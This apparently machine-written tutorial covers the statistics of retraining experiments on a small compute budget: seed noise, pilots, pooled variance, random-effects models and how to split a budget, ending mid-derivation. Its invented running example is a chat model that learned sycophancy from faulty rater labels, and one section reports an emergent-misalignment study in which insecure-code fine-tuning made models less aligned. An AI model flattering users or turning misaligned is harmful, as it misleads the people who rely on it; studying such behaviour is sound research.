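# Designing retraining experiments with enough statistical power on a small compute budget

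## What a retraining experiment measures and why repeated runs differ

A retraining experiment tests what causes a trained model's behaviour. Researchers make one change to the training data or the recipe, train the model again, and compare its behaviour with that of models trained without the change. Training is partly random, so two models trained on the same data with the same recipe will usually get different scores on the same test. A gap between a changed and an unchanged model therefore means little until researchers know how much scores differ between unchanged models. A team with money for a dozen training runs has to plan for this variation before it starts.

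A *run* is one complete training of a model, ending in one set of weights. A *condition*, or arm, is one version of the recipe or data being compared. A *seed* is the number the software uses to generate a run's random choices. If two runs of the same condition differ only in their seeds, any difference between their results is due to chance.

The experiment estimates the *average effect over seeds*, which is one condition's average score over all the seeds one might have picked, minus the other condition's average. A pair of runs, one from each condition, gives a single noisy estimate of this effect. The average doesn't show how the effect varies between runs. For example, a change that raises every run's score by 4 points has the same average effect as one that raises half the runs by 8 points and leaves the rest unchanged.

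### The running example

In an invented example, a team's chat model is sycophantic. It praises bad plans and abandons correct answers when users object. The team suspects that the human raters whose judgements shaped the model caused this behaviour. All numbers in the example are also invented.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that has already learned language from a large body of text. *Preference data* consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a rater preferred. Developers use these labels to train a *reward model*, usually a language model with a small new output layer (a head) that gives each answer a single score. In reinforcement learning, the chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. If raters often mistakenly marked the flattering answer as better, the reward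 model will score flattery highly and the chat model will learn to flatter.

To save memory, the team trains small adapters with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each large weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, this means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million.

The team rechecks its labels and sets up two conditions, original labels and corrected labels. Each run trains a reward model on one set of labels and then fine-tunes the chat model against that reward model. The score is the percentage of sycophantic answers.

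| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Answers scored per run | 2,000 |
| Run-to-run standard deviation | 3 percentage points |
| Smallest effect worth finding | 4 percentage points |
| Cost of a run with 1.5 billion parameters | 10 GPU-hours |
| Cost of a run with 7 billion parameters | 60 GPU-hours |
| Total budget | 240 GPU-hours |

The budget buys 24 runs of the small model or four of the large one.

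### Statistical terms

The *standard deviation* measures how widely individual runs scatter around their condition's average. If scores follow a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a standard deviation of 3 points means that about two in three runs fall within 3 points of the average and 19 in 20 within 6. The *standard error* measures the uncertainty of the average. It equals the standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of runs, so it shrinks with more runs, while the standard deviation stays about the same. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, illustrates the difference with blood sugar readings from 36 people. The readings have a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, and their average has a standard error of 30/√36, or 5 mg/dL.

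A comparison involves two averages, each with its own error. With n independent runs per condition, the standard error of the difference in the example is 3 × √(2/n) points. With one run per condition, the standard error is 4.2 points, which is larger than the effect the team hopes to find. Even if the corrected labels had no effect, two such runs would differ by 4 points or more about 35% of the time.

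Single runs can still settle a question when the effect is very large. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of fine-tuned tutoring models, trained each condition once and so had no estimate of run-to-run variance. Its main finding was a collapse in 100% of cases at every adapter rank, which chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain. Such differences could explain a 4-point effect.

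A *false positive* is a conclusion that the change had an effect when it had none. A *false negative* is a failure to detect a real effect. Researchers use the *p-value* to limit false positives. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define it as the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed if every assumption behind the test is correct, including the assumption of no effect. By convention, an effect counts as significant when p is 0.05 or less, which limits false positives to 5% of the cases where no effect exists. The p-value is not the probability that the labels made no difference. A large p-value is not evidence that they made none either, because an experiment with few runs often cannot detect a real effect.

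A *95% confidence interval* is the range of effect sizes that the same test would not reject at the 0.05 level. If the team saw a drop of 5 points with a standard error of 1.5, the interval would run from about 2 to 8 points. Over many repetitions of the experiment, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect, but this does not mean that any particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

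*Statistical power* is the probability that the planned test detects an effect of a stated size if that effect is real. *Tutorials in population neuroimaging* gives the conventional range as 80 to 95%, and the team settles for 80%. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even at 80% power, if two teams study the same real effect, there is a 32% chance that exactly one of them detects it. Readers will then think the two results contradict each other.

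The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that a design detects with the chosen power. For 80% power and a 0.05 threshold it is (1.96 + 0.84) times the standard error of the difference, a formula that *Moving beyond the average* applies to randomised health trials. The 1.96 keeps false positives at 5%, and the 0.84 adds enough margin for a real effect to clear the threshold four times in five. To detect 4 points, then, the team needs a standard error of at most 4/2.8, or 1.43 points. (The multiplier 2.8 presumes a known standard deviation. It grows when the team has to estimate the standard deviation from a handful of runs.)

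The minimum detectable effect is a property of the experiment's design, not of the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an example by Miller in which sampling more responses per question cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5% with the same model and questions.

### Ten runs of one configuration

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed early on, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, how easily chance can be mistaken for an effect. They trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They then split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different methods. A two-sample t-test, averaged over the whole course of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, even though the groups differed only in their seeds.

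The p-value deserves some suspicion because it is computed from the whole training curve, not from final scores, and the main text does not explain how the runs were split. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some will always show a large difference between the groups. If ten typical draws from a normal distribution are split into the five highest and the five lowest, the t-test gives a t of about 4 and a p of about 0.003. A random split would reach p ≤ 0.05 only about one time in twenty. The demonstration therefore proves that two groups of five identically configured runs can look very different, but not that five runs per group are never enough. The p-value protects against a false positive only if the grouping was settled before anyone saw the scores.

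### What varies between runs

Repeated fine-tuning runs start from the same trained weights, but the new parts of the model, the A matrix of each LoRA adapter and the head of the reward model, start from random numbers. The software also shuffles the training data, and the order matters because each update starts from the weights that earlier examples produced. Dropout, if the recipe includes it, randomly switches off some of the network's internal signals at each step to discourage overfitting. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), the seed set only the adapter's starting values and the data order, yet changing it moved a benchmark score by 7.7 points.

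Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation, the text that the model samples during training. If the model samples different answers to the same prompt in two runs, it receives different rewards and therefore learns from different data. The seed may also determine which prompts are used for training. In the reinforcement learning runs of *WinDOM* (2026), it determined the choice and order of the 8,000 training prompts as well as the sampled answers.

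Hardware arithmetic is the least obvious source of variation between runs. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 1000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. GPUs split long sums into partial sums, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that the grouping depends on the chip and on the shape of the matrices. Switching GPU models halfway through an experiment therefore changes the arithmetic.

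No seed controls this last source, and the evidence on how much it matters is mixed. In *AQLoRA* (2026), three LoRA runs with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, against 0.25 for six runs with different seeds. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the result doesn't support the idea that a fixed seed makes a run repeatable. Dufour, Efros and Pérez found the opposite for image generators in *The FID Lottery* (2026). Their 24 same-seed retrainings ended with clearly different weights, but image-quality scores had a standard deviation of only 0.047, against 0.438 when everything varied. Many frameworks offer a deterministic mode that removes the problem. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), it made fine-tuning exactly repeatable without slowing it down, at least at that small scale.

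The "seed" in a published result may also control only some of the randomness in training. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed changed the initial weights and dropout but not the data shuffling, so all three runs in each group saw the data in the same order. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise and data-order noise separately, and smooths both by averaging each run's last few checkpoints before taking the standard deviation. Before reusing a published standard deviation, it helps to check which kinds of noise it includes and whether they were smoothed.

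All of the team's runs start from the same base model, which could have come out differently with another pretraining seed. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports a grid of seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds each, in which the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in the outcome. Runs from a single checkpoint can't measure that variation, so the team's result holds for that checkpoint and may not hold for others.

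Finally, part of the spread may come from the test and not from the models. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.149%, close to the 0.145% predicted by a calculation that treated each model's errors as independent random events. Runs that did best on one half of the test images were no better than average on the other half. Jordan also found exceptions, such as unstable fine-tuning and test data unlike the training data, where some runs really were better than others. The invented team's results resemble these exceptions. Independent random errors on 2,000 answers can produce a standard deviation of at most 1.1 points, so most of the team's 3 points must reflect real differences between the trained models.

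### Why the sources do not add up

Measuring each source of variation separately and summing may not give the total variation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models of 300 million parameters on deterministic hardware, so only initialisation and data order could vary. Across five models for each option, the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only initialisation varied, 0.0072 when only data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two contributions were independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) would add, and the combined standard deviation would be √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105, rather than the measured 0.0082.

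The shortfall makes sense if the two sources interact. The total variance then has a part I from initialisation, a part O from order, and a part X from particular combinations of the two. Varying initialisation under one fixed order measures I + X on average, because each new initialisation also makes a new combination with that order. Varying order alone likewise measures O + X. Adding the two results counts X twice, while varying both at once counts it once. Taken at face value, the figures imply that X is about 63% of the total variance.

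Five runs per option are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, however. The true value behind the 0.0082 could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.005 to 0.024, a range that includes 0.0105. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) provides stronger evidence, from 100 image classifiers trained for each source of randomness. Initialisation, data order, random image alterations and hardware arithmetic each produced a standard deviation in accuracy of between 0.22 and 0.25 points. If the variances simply added, all four sources together would produce a standard deviation of 0.47, but the measured value was 0.26.

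Their explanation is that training is unstable. They changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, and after three epochs (passes through the data) the altered model's accuracy was 41%, against 31% for the original. Across many such runs, this change produced nearly the full spread of final scores. Any disturbance can therefore move a run to another of the outcomes the recipe allows, and a second disturbance mostly replaces that outcome with another from the same range.

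So whether an initialisation is good depends on the data order it is paired with. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* crossed the initialisations and data orders of ten seeds, which made 90 new combinations. A seed's original score predicted neither how well its initialisation did with other data orders nor how well its data order did with other initialisations. These results are consistent with an interaction between the two, but one run per combination is not enough to separate that interaction from leftover noise.

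Holding data order fixed in every run would have lowered the standard deviation in Kim and colleagues' measurements only from 0.0082 to 0.0076, so the team cannot rely on it to make the experiment much less noisy.

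## Measuring run-to-run noise in a pilot

To plan its experiment, the team needs to estimate the run-to-run standard deviation. It can do this with a *pilot*, in which it trains a single condition several times and changes only the seed.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured run-to-run noise only after they had compared training recipes. They fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and compared the recipes by accuracy on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, common sense and logic. Their best model scored 76.5, slightly below the 77.2 of the model they started from. For several weeks they blamed the training data and built five more versions of it, none of which helped. Then they trained one recipe with three seeds and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five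 conclusions they had already written down. They now advise running this control before comparing any recipes.

### Retraining one condition

The invented team trains its original-label condition six times, which takes 60 GPU-hours. If the recipe, software and GPU model stay the same, these runs can later serve as part of the original-label arm, so none of the 24 runs in the budget is used only for the pilot.

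Each pilot run has to repeat everything that the real experiment will repeat, which for the team includes training the reward model. If all six runs shared one reward model, the pilot would miss the variation that comes from training it. *StudentSim* (2026), a project that trains models to imitate individual students, reran both training stages from scratch for every replicate, with new seeds for the trainer and the data sampler. The standard deviation was only 0.0009 on a chess score of 0.515.

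A standard deviation borrowed from another recipe is a poor substitute for one measured in a pilot, because noise varies unpredictably with the data and the test. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares the effects of seeds and of model compression on how evenly speech models serve different groups of speakers. With 460 hours of training speech, the spread across seeds exceeded the spread due to compression in 23 of 30 cases. With 960 hours, it did so in only 6. But more training sometimes increased the noise. The standard deviation across seeds rose by a factor of 1.37 between 100 and 460 hours, and by a factor of 1.2 when training on the 460 hours lasted three epochs.

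Run-to-run noise also depends on the test. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) describes a method that trains an input image instead of the model's weights. Across three seeds, the method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 3.1 points on four tasks and 7.4 points on a fifth.

### Checking that the seeds work

Runs with different seed numbers can still be identical. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight fine-tuning methods on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school math problems. All eight methods ran in OXRL, a framework in which 51 algorithms share the same model loading, data handling and evaluation code. The project took about 240 runs and 235 GPU-hours, and cost roughly $705.

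One of the methods, DPO (direct preference optimisation), trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DPO scored 51.18% with all three seeds (42, 123 and 456). Li traced the identical scores to the DistributedSampler in PyTorch, a widely used training library. The sampler shuffles the data and divides them among GPUs, using its own seed, which is 0 by default. Li's code never passed the run's seed to it, so every run used the same examples in the same order. The runs also started from the same weights, and their arithmetic was deterministic, so the three "replicates" were the same run repeated. Their standard deviation of zero would have made even the smallest difference between methods look certain.

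After Li corrected the code, the three DPO runs scored 49.58, 49.43 and 48.22. SimPO, a variant of DPO, scored 43.44 before the correction and between 36.85 and 41.09 after it. The correction may not have reached every run, because at 3 billion parameters the new seed-42 scores for DPO and SimPO match the old ones to two decimal places.

In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, the seeds did not affect the data shuffle. This fault was harder to notice because the scores still varied between runs, with standard deviations that looked normal, from 0.001 to 0.011 on tests scored from 0 to 1. The paper treats these figures as a lower bound on the full variation. The remedy is one line of code, a call to the training library's `set_seed` function immediately before training starts.

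Comparing scores therefore catches only a complete failure of the seeds. The team should check each source of randomness separately, and for most of them it can stop the trial runs after a few steps. A *hash*, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file, makes the comparison easy because identical files always have the same hash and different files almost never do.

| What to compare | Runs with different seeds | Runs with the same seed |
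|---|---|---|
| Order of the first 1,000 training examples | Should differ | Should match |
| Hash of the starting A matrices and reward-model head | Should differ | Should match |
| Answers sampled in the first reinforcement learning step | Should differ | Should match, apart from rounding effects |
| Hash of the final weights | Should differ | Matches only if the arithmetic is deterministic |

The B matrices of a LoRA adapter normally start at zero, so their starting hashes match in every run, whether or not a seed reached the training code. Different final weights don't show that one did either, because rounding differences can change the weights without it. If two final hashes match, however, the runs are duplicates.

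Hashes would also have explained why, in 12 of the 20 DPO variants that Li tested, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds but accuracy differed.

### Plotting every run

The next step is to plot each run as its own dot, since an average with an error bar can hide the shape of the results. In the team's six pilot runs, 41, 37, 44, 40, 36 and 42% of answers are sycophantic, so the dots form a single cluster around 40%.

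The Greek scores look different, with two near 76 and one almost 8 points lower. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this more as an occasional training failure, affecting roughly one run in three, than as ordinary run-to-run noise. Three runs can hardly establish that rate, because one failure in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

Two other measurements help explain the low run. Its logic score was 35.6, against 56.2 and 54.0 in the other two runs. If the three subjects count equally towards the overall score, logic accounts for about 6.5 of the 7.6 missing points. The low run also left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% in the others.

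The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that changing the seed could cut the share of true statements a model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on the other two classes stayed the same. They concluded that the model's default guess had moved from "true" to "unknown" and that its reasoning ability had not changed.

The team should keep collapsed runs in the average and report how many occurred in each condition. The experiment estimates an average over all seeds, and collapse is one of the outcomes the recipe produces. Dropping collapsed runs as outliers would limit the estimate to runs that happened to train well. If corrected labels made collapse rarer, it would also hide one of their main benefits.

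Replacing a failed run causes the same problem. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* tried to retrain one baseline with three seeds, but training diverged partway through. The results table instead shows the baseline's score from an earlier single run, and a note explains why. Without the note, readers would not know that this recipe sometimes fails.

A hardware crash or a wrong configuration file is a legitimate reason to discard a run, as long as the team would have discarded it whatever its score. Repeating a collapsed run with the same seed can help explain the collapse. The seed's random choices are the likely cause if the run collapses again, but if it trains normally, differences in rounding were enough to cause the first collapse.

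A pilot can also greatly underestimate run-to-run noise. If Kirouane and Petrocheilos had used only seeds 42 and 44, their standard deviation would have been 0.14 points instead of 4.4. If one run in ten collapses, a six-run pilot will contain no collapses 53% of the time.

### Estimating the standard deviation

The standard deviation of n runs is

s = √[Σ(x − x̄)² / (n − 1)],

where x is each run's score and x̄ is their average. The team's average is 40, and the squared distances from it add up to 46. Dividing by 5 gives 9.2, and the square root is 3.0 points.

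The divisor is n − 1 because scores lie closer to their own average than to the true one, so dividing by n would make the noise look too small. The value n − 1 is called the *degrees of freedom*, and it measures how much information the estimate rests on. Some software divides by n by default, which understates the standard deviation by 18% when there are three runs. Li's printed figures have this problem, so the standard deviation of the corrected DPO runs is 0.75, not the printed 0.61.

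The estimated standard deviation also needs a confidence interval. If scores are normally distributed, the sum of squared distances divided by the true variance follows a *chi-square distribution* with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With 5 degrees of freedom, this ratio falls between 0.83 and 12.83 in 95% of pilots. The team's sum is 46, so its 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from √(46/12.83) to √(46/0.83), or 1.9 to 7.4 points.

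| Pilot runs | Cost (GPU-hours) | 95% interval if the estimate is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 1.6 to 18.9 |
| 4 | 40 | 1.7 to 11.2 |
| 6 | 60 | 1.9 to 7.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.1 to 5.5 |
| 20 | 200 | 2.3 to 4.4 |

Going from three runs to six removes most of the extreme uncertainty at the upper end of the interval, and further runs help less. These intervals depend heavily on the assumption that results are normally distributed, so they are unreliable for a training recipe that occasionally collapses.

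For their three Greek runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos report a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with an interval of 2.3 to 27.7. Taking 4.4 as the true value and aiming for 90% power, they calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per arm to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. They did not have enough compute for either. The figure of 11 is also very uncertain, since the ends of the interval would imply 3 and about 400 seeds.

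They judged their effects mainly against the 7.7-point range between the best and worst run. The range is a poor threshold because it grows with the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, it averages 1.7 standard deviations with three runs and 3.1 with ten. It was also too lenient here, because the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 4.4 × √2, or 6.2 points, and would have to exceed about 12 points to be significant.

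The same noise weakens findings of no effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos concluded that data selection does nothing after training one model on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning and another on 15,607 chosen at random. The first scored 69.5 and the second 69.0. The standard error is about 6 points, so selection could have raised or lowered accuracy by 10 points without showing up in this comparison.

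One accuracy effect did hold up across many separately trained models. About half of the training data contained written-out reasoning, and the other half contained only direct answers. Some models trained on the reasoning half alone, and others had a second phase that added the direct answers. A single pair of these models differed by 6.3 points, which proves little. But across the whole project, the six reasoning-only models averaged 73.6 and the nine two-phase models averaged 66.7, and the reasoning-only model scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings. The six included all three seeds of the original control, even the low run.

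A *permutation test* on this difference gave a p-value of 0.0008. The test calculates how often a difference this large would arise if the labels "reasoning-only" and "two-phase" were assigned at random. There are 5,005 ways to give six of 15 models the first label, and the p-value corresponds to about four of them.

The models also differed in which version of the training data they used, which weakens the evidence. Shuffling labels only among models trained on the same version left just 16 possible arrangements. The real one ranked second, giving a p-value of 0.125, and the lowest possible p-value was 0.0625. The 15 models show a real difference between the groups, but it is less certain that the second training phase caused it.

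### Pooling estimates from several conditions

A team with a few runs in each of several conditions can combine them into one estimate of the noise. It measures each run's distance from the average of its own condition, so that differences between conditions do not count as noise. It squares these distances, adds them up, and divides by the total degrees of freedom. Li's corrected runs at 1.5 billion parameters are an example. They cover supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, and four methods that learn from preferences.

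| Method | Scores with three seeds (%) | Standard deviation | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 0.72 | 1.04 |
| IPO | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| KTO | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 2.17 | 9.38 |
| DPO | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| SimPO | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 2.18 | 9.54 |

The squared distances add up to 21.2. Each method contributes 2 degrees of freedom, making 10 in total, so the pooled standard deviation is √(21.2/10), or 1.46 points. Its 95% interval is 1.0 to 2.6. DPO's three runs alone would give an interval of 0.4 to 4.7.

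Pooling assumes that every condition has the same true variance. SimPO's standard deviation is eight times IPO's, so its variance is 64 times as large, but three runs per method are too few to show whether the true variances differ. If five methods were equally noisy and each had three runs, the largest sample variance would still be about 200 or more times the smallest 5% of the time. If the methods really do differ, the pooled figure overstates the noise in IPO and understates it in SimPO.

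*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pooled estimates of run-to-run noise on a larger scale. The researchers fine-tuned three models on answers to opinion surveys and varied the share of answers typical of Democrats from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps. Their agreement score is the percentage of the model's answers that match the Democratic majority view, out of those that match either party's. The training paths combined SFT, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. They repeated every stage with three seeds, calculated the standard deviation at each of the 11 mixtures and pooled the results.

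| Training path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

All figures are pooled standard deviations in percentage points. Adding a final DPO stage after SFT reduced the noise in all three models. GRPO after SFT roughly doubled the noise in Qwen and nearly tripled it in OLMo, perhaps because the sampled answers add randomness, but reduced it in Llama. The invented team trains with reinforcement learning, so it could not safely use a standard deviation from a DPO study, or even from a GRPO study of another model.

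Eleven mixtures with three seeds each give at most 22 degrees of freedom, because the mixtures used the same three seeds and, in the longer paths, shared models from earlier stages. If one seed tends to raise the score at every mixture, the 11 estimates are largely redundant. For GRPO on Qwen, 22 degrees of freedom would give an interval of 5 to 9 points. With only 2, the worst case, the interval would be 3 to 40 points. Li's five methods also shared their seeds, so 10 degrees of freedom is an upper limit.

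Liu and colleagues' results also show how pooling can hide unequal noise. They report a second measure, amplification, the distance between the agreement score and the share of Democratic answers in the data. That share is fixed at any given mixture, so both measures have the same standard deviation there. For the last path in the table on Llama, though, the pooled standard deviation is 5.6 points for agreement and only 2.0 for amplification, because the amplification figure leaves out the mixtures with 0, 50 and 100% Democratic answers. Those three must therefore have a pooled standard deviation of about 10 points, five times that of the other eight. The overall figure of 5.6 could badly mislead anyone planning an experiment at one of these mixtures.

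The team ran its pilot only on the original labels, so using the result for both conditions assumes that corrected labels produce the same amount of noise. Three runs of each condition would have given a crude test of this assumption and an early estimate of the effect, but with 4 degrees of freedom for estimating the noise instead of 5.

### Choosing the outcome measure

The team can compute several candidate scores from the same pilot runs without extra training. A useful score has a small standard deviation across runs compared with the effect the team expects to see in it.

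In the Greek study, the three seeds varied widely in accuracy but behaved similarly in other ways. All three models reasoned in Greek throughout, with typical reasoning lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words. Relative to its average, length was no steadier than accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 7% against 6%. Length was still useful because fine-tuning changed it so much, from about 1,010 words to about 150. That is a change of roughly 80 standard deviations, while the largest accuracy effect was only 1.4. A difference of 15 words between two recipes would have been just as hard to detect as that accuracy effect.

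A measure can also have low noise because it is at its limit. Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that the share of reasoning in Greek was already at its maximum, so it could not have improved further.

Measures of behaviour can be as noisy as measures of ability. The share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41% across the same three Greek runs. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two models with three seeds each and scored them for 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. On average, the bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Sycophancy is also a behavioural tendency, so the team has no reason to expect it to be stable.

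The team could score how often a model praises bad plans and how often it abandons correct answers separately, or combine them into one percentage. It should decide before it trains any model on corrected labels, when it has seen only one condition and cannot pick the measure that happens to favour its hypothesis. It should also distrust whichever measure has the lowest standard deviation, because the smallest of several rough estimates is probably too small by luck. The team keeps the combined percentage, which has a standard deviation of 3 points, because the suspected labelling errors should affect both behaviours.

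## Treating the seed as a random effect

The team scores 2,000 answers from each run, so one run per condition gives it 4,000 data points. A standard test on those answers would show whether the two trained models differ, but not whether the labels caused the difference, because all 2,000 answers in a run come from the same weights. If a run's seed happens to produce an unusually sycophantic model, the whole run's score goes up.

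*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes this error in psychological research on language models. Repeated answers from one model may be independent draws from its outputs, but they share the same parameters and training history. Researchers who treat them like answers from different people therefore overstate their sample size. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) avoids the error by using the training run as the unit of replication and treating saved checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run.

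In the running example, the variance between runs is 9. If 40% of answers are sycophantic, a single answer scored as 0 or 100 has a variance of 40 × 60, or 2,400, so sampling 2,000 answers contributes only 1.2 of that 9. The other 7.8 comes from differences between the trained models, and a test on individual answers leaves it out.

With one run per condition, that test would use a standard error of 1.5 points when the real one is 4.2. If the labels had no effect, the result would be significant 47% of the time. Scoring more answers makes the problem worse, because the test's standard error shrinks while the real one hardly changes. At 20,000 answers per run, the false positive rate is 81%. With 2,000 answers per run, pooling the answers from 12 runs per condition leaves the rate at 47%. Those 2,000 answers from one run provide about as much evidence about the recipe as one answer from each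 of 270 separately trained models.

### Two seeds with opposite results

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, behaves badly on unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned 12 open models on secure code and on insecure code, with results from two seeds for 11 of them. Each trained model completed 240 sentences three times, and another language model graded the 720 completions for alignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect is the secure model's average score minus the insecure model's, so a positive number means insecure code made the model less aligned.

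For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the effect was +0.33 (p = .057) with the first seed and −0.37 (p = .038) with the second. A team that had used only the second seed would have found statistically significant evidence that insecure code improves alignment.

Both p-values come from t-tests on individual completions. Each test compares one secure model with one insecure model, so the standard errors don't include variation between training runs. The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.17 and 0.18. The two effects differ by 0.70, with a standard error of 0.25, so sampling completions alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p ≈ .005).

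This model is an extreme case, however. Seven of the 11 models, including this one, have exact p-values for both seeds, and the same calculation shows no clear disagreement between seeds in the other six. Together, the seven gaps between seeds are somewhat larger than answer sampling predicts, but not significantly so (p ≈ .1). The study therefore shows that changing the seed can reverse a result, but not that it usually does.

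Treating each seed's effect as one data point gives an average effect of −0.02 for Llama-3.3. Two seeds leave one degree of freedom, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.5 to +4.4, nearly half the scale in each direction. Even the largest average effect in the study, 3.74 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, has a p-value of .11 in this analysis.

Pooling the gaps between seeds in all 11 models gives a standard deviation of 0.53 with 11 degrees of freedom, which narrows the Llama interval to between −0.85 and +0.81. Pooling assumes that the models are equally noisy, which is probably wrong because the standard errors from answer sampling alone range from 0.17 to more than 1.

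Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment consistent only if it is significant with both seeds. Two models met this criterion, and three more showed a significant effect with only one seed. Requiring two significant results is safer than requiring one, but each test still leaves out run-to-run variation.

### A model of the scores

A better analysis gives each source of variation its own term. The score of one answer is

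y = μ + βx + a + b + c + e,

where μ is the average with original labels, x is 0 for original and 1 for corrected labels, and β is the effect the team wants to estimate. Statisticians call β a *fixed effect*, because it is a single unknown number.

The other four terms are *random effects*, sources of variation whose observed levels are a sample from a larger population. The term a is the effect of the seed, which shifts every answer in a run. The term b is the effect of the prompt, since some prompts elicit flattery from any model. The term c is the effect of a particular combination of seed and prompt, since one run may handle a prompt worse than another. The last term, e, is the randomness in sampling an answer.

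Each random effect has mean zero and its own variance, called its *variance component*. Suppose a condition has n runs, and each run gives r answers to each of m prompts. Averaging over all the answers divides each variance component by the number of independent draws of that effect, so we only need to count the draws of each effect in the condition.

| Source | Variance component | Independent draws | Contribution to the variance of the condition's mean |
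|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Vₐ | n | Vₐ/n |
| Prompt | V_b | m | V_b/m |
| Seed-by-prompt | V_c | n × m | V_c/(nm) |
| Answer sampling | Vₑ | n × m × r | Vₑ/(nmr) |

If the effects are independent, the variance of the mean is the sum of the last column. More answers shrink only the lower rows. More runs shrink every row except the prompt row. That row cancels when the team subtracts one condition from the other, provided both conditions use the same prompts. For a fixed number of answers, it is better to use many prompts once each than a few prompts repeatedly, because adding prompts reduces V_c/(nm) and repeating them doesn't.

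In this version of the model, corrected labels have the same effect on every prompt. If they actually help mainly with bad business plans, for example, the average effect depends on how many business plans are in the test. A *random slope* is a term that lets the effect of the condition vary between prompts or runs. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adding one in such cases, unless the software cannot fit the larger model. The team needs a random slope for prompts to make claims about prompts outside its test.

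### Dividing the budget between runs and answers

The formula also shows how many answers each run should provide. Let C be the cost of training one run, k the cost of one answer, and M the number of answers per run. Write S for the seed variance and A for the variance of a single answer within a run. The variance of a condition's mean is (S + A/M)/n, and its cost is n(C + kM). Adding runs lowers the variance and raises the cost in the same proportion, so the best M is the one that minimises their product:

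(S + A/M)(C + kM) = SC + Ak + SkM + AC/M.

Only the last two terms depend on M. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

M = √[(C/k) × (A/S)].

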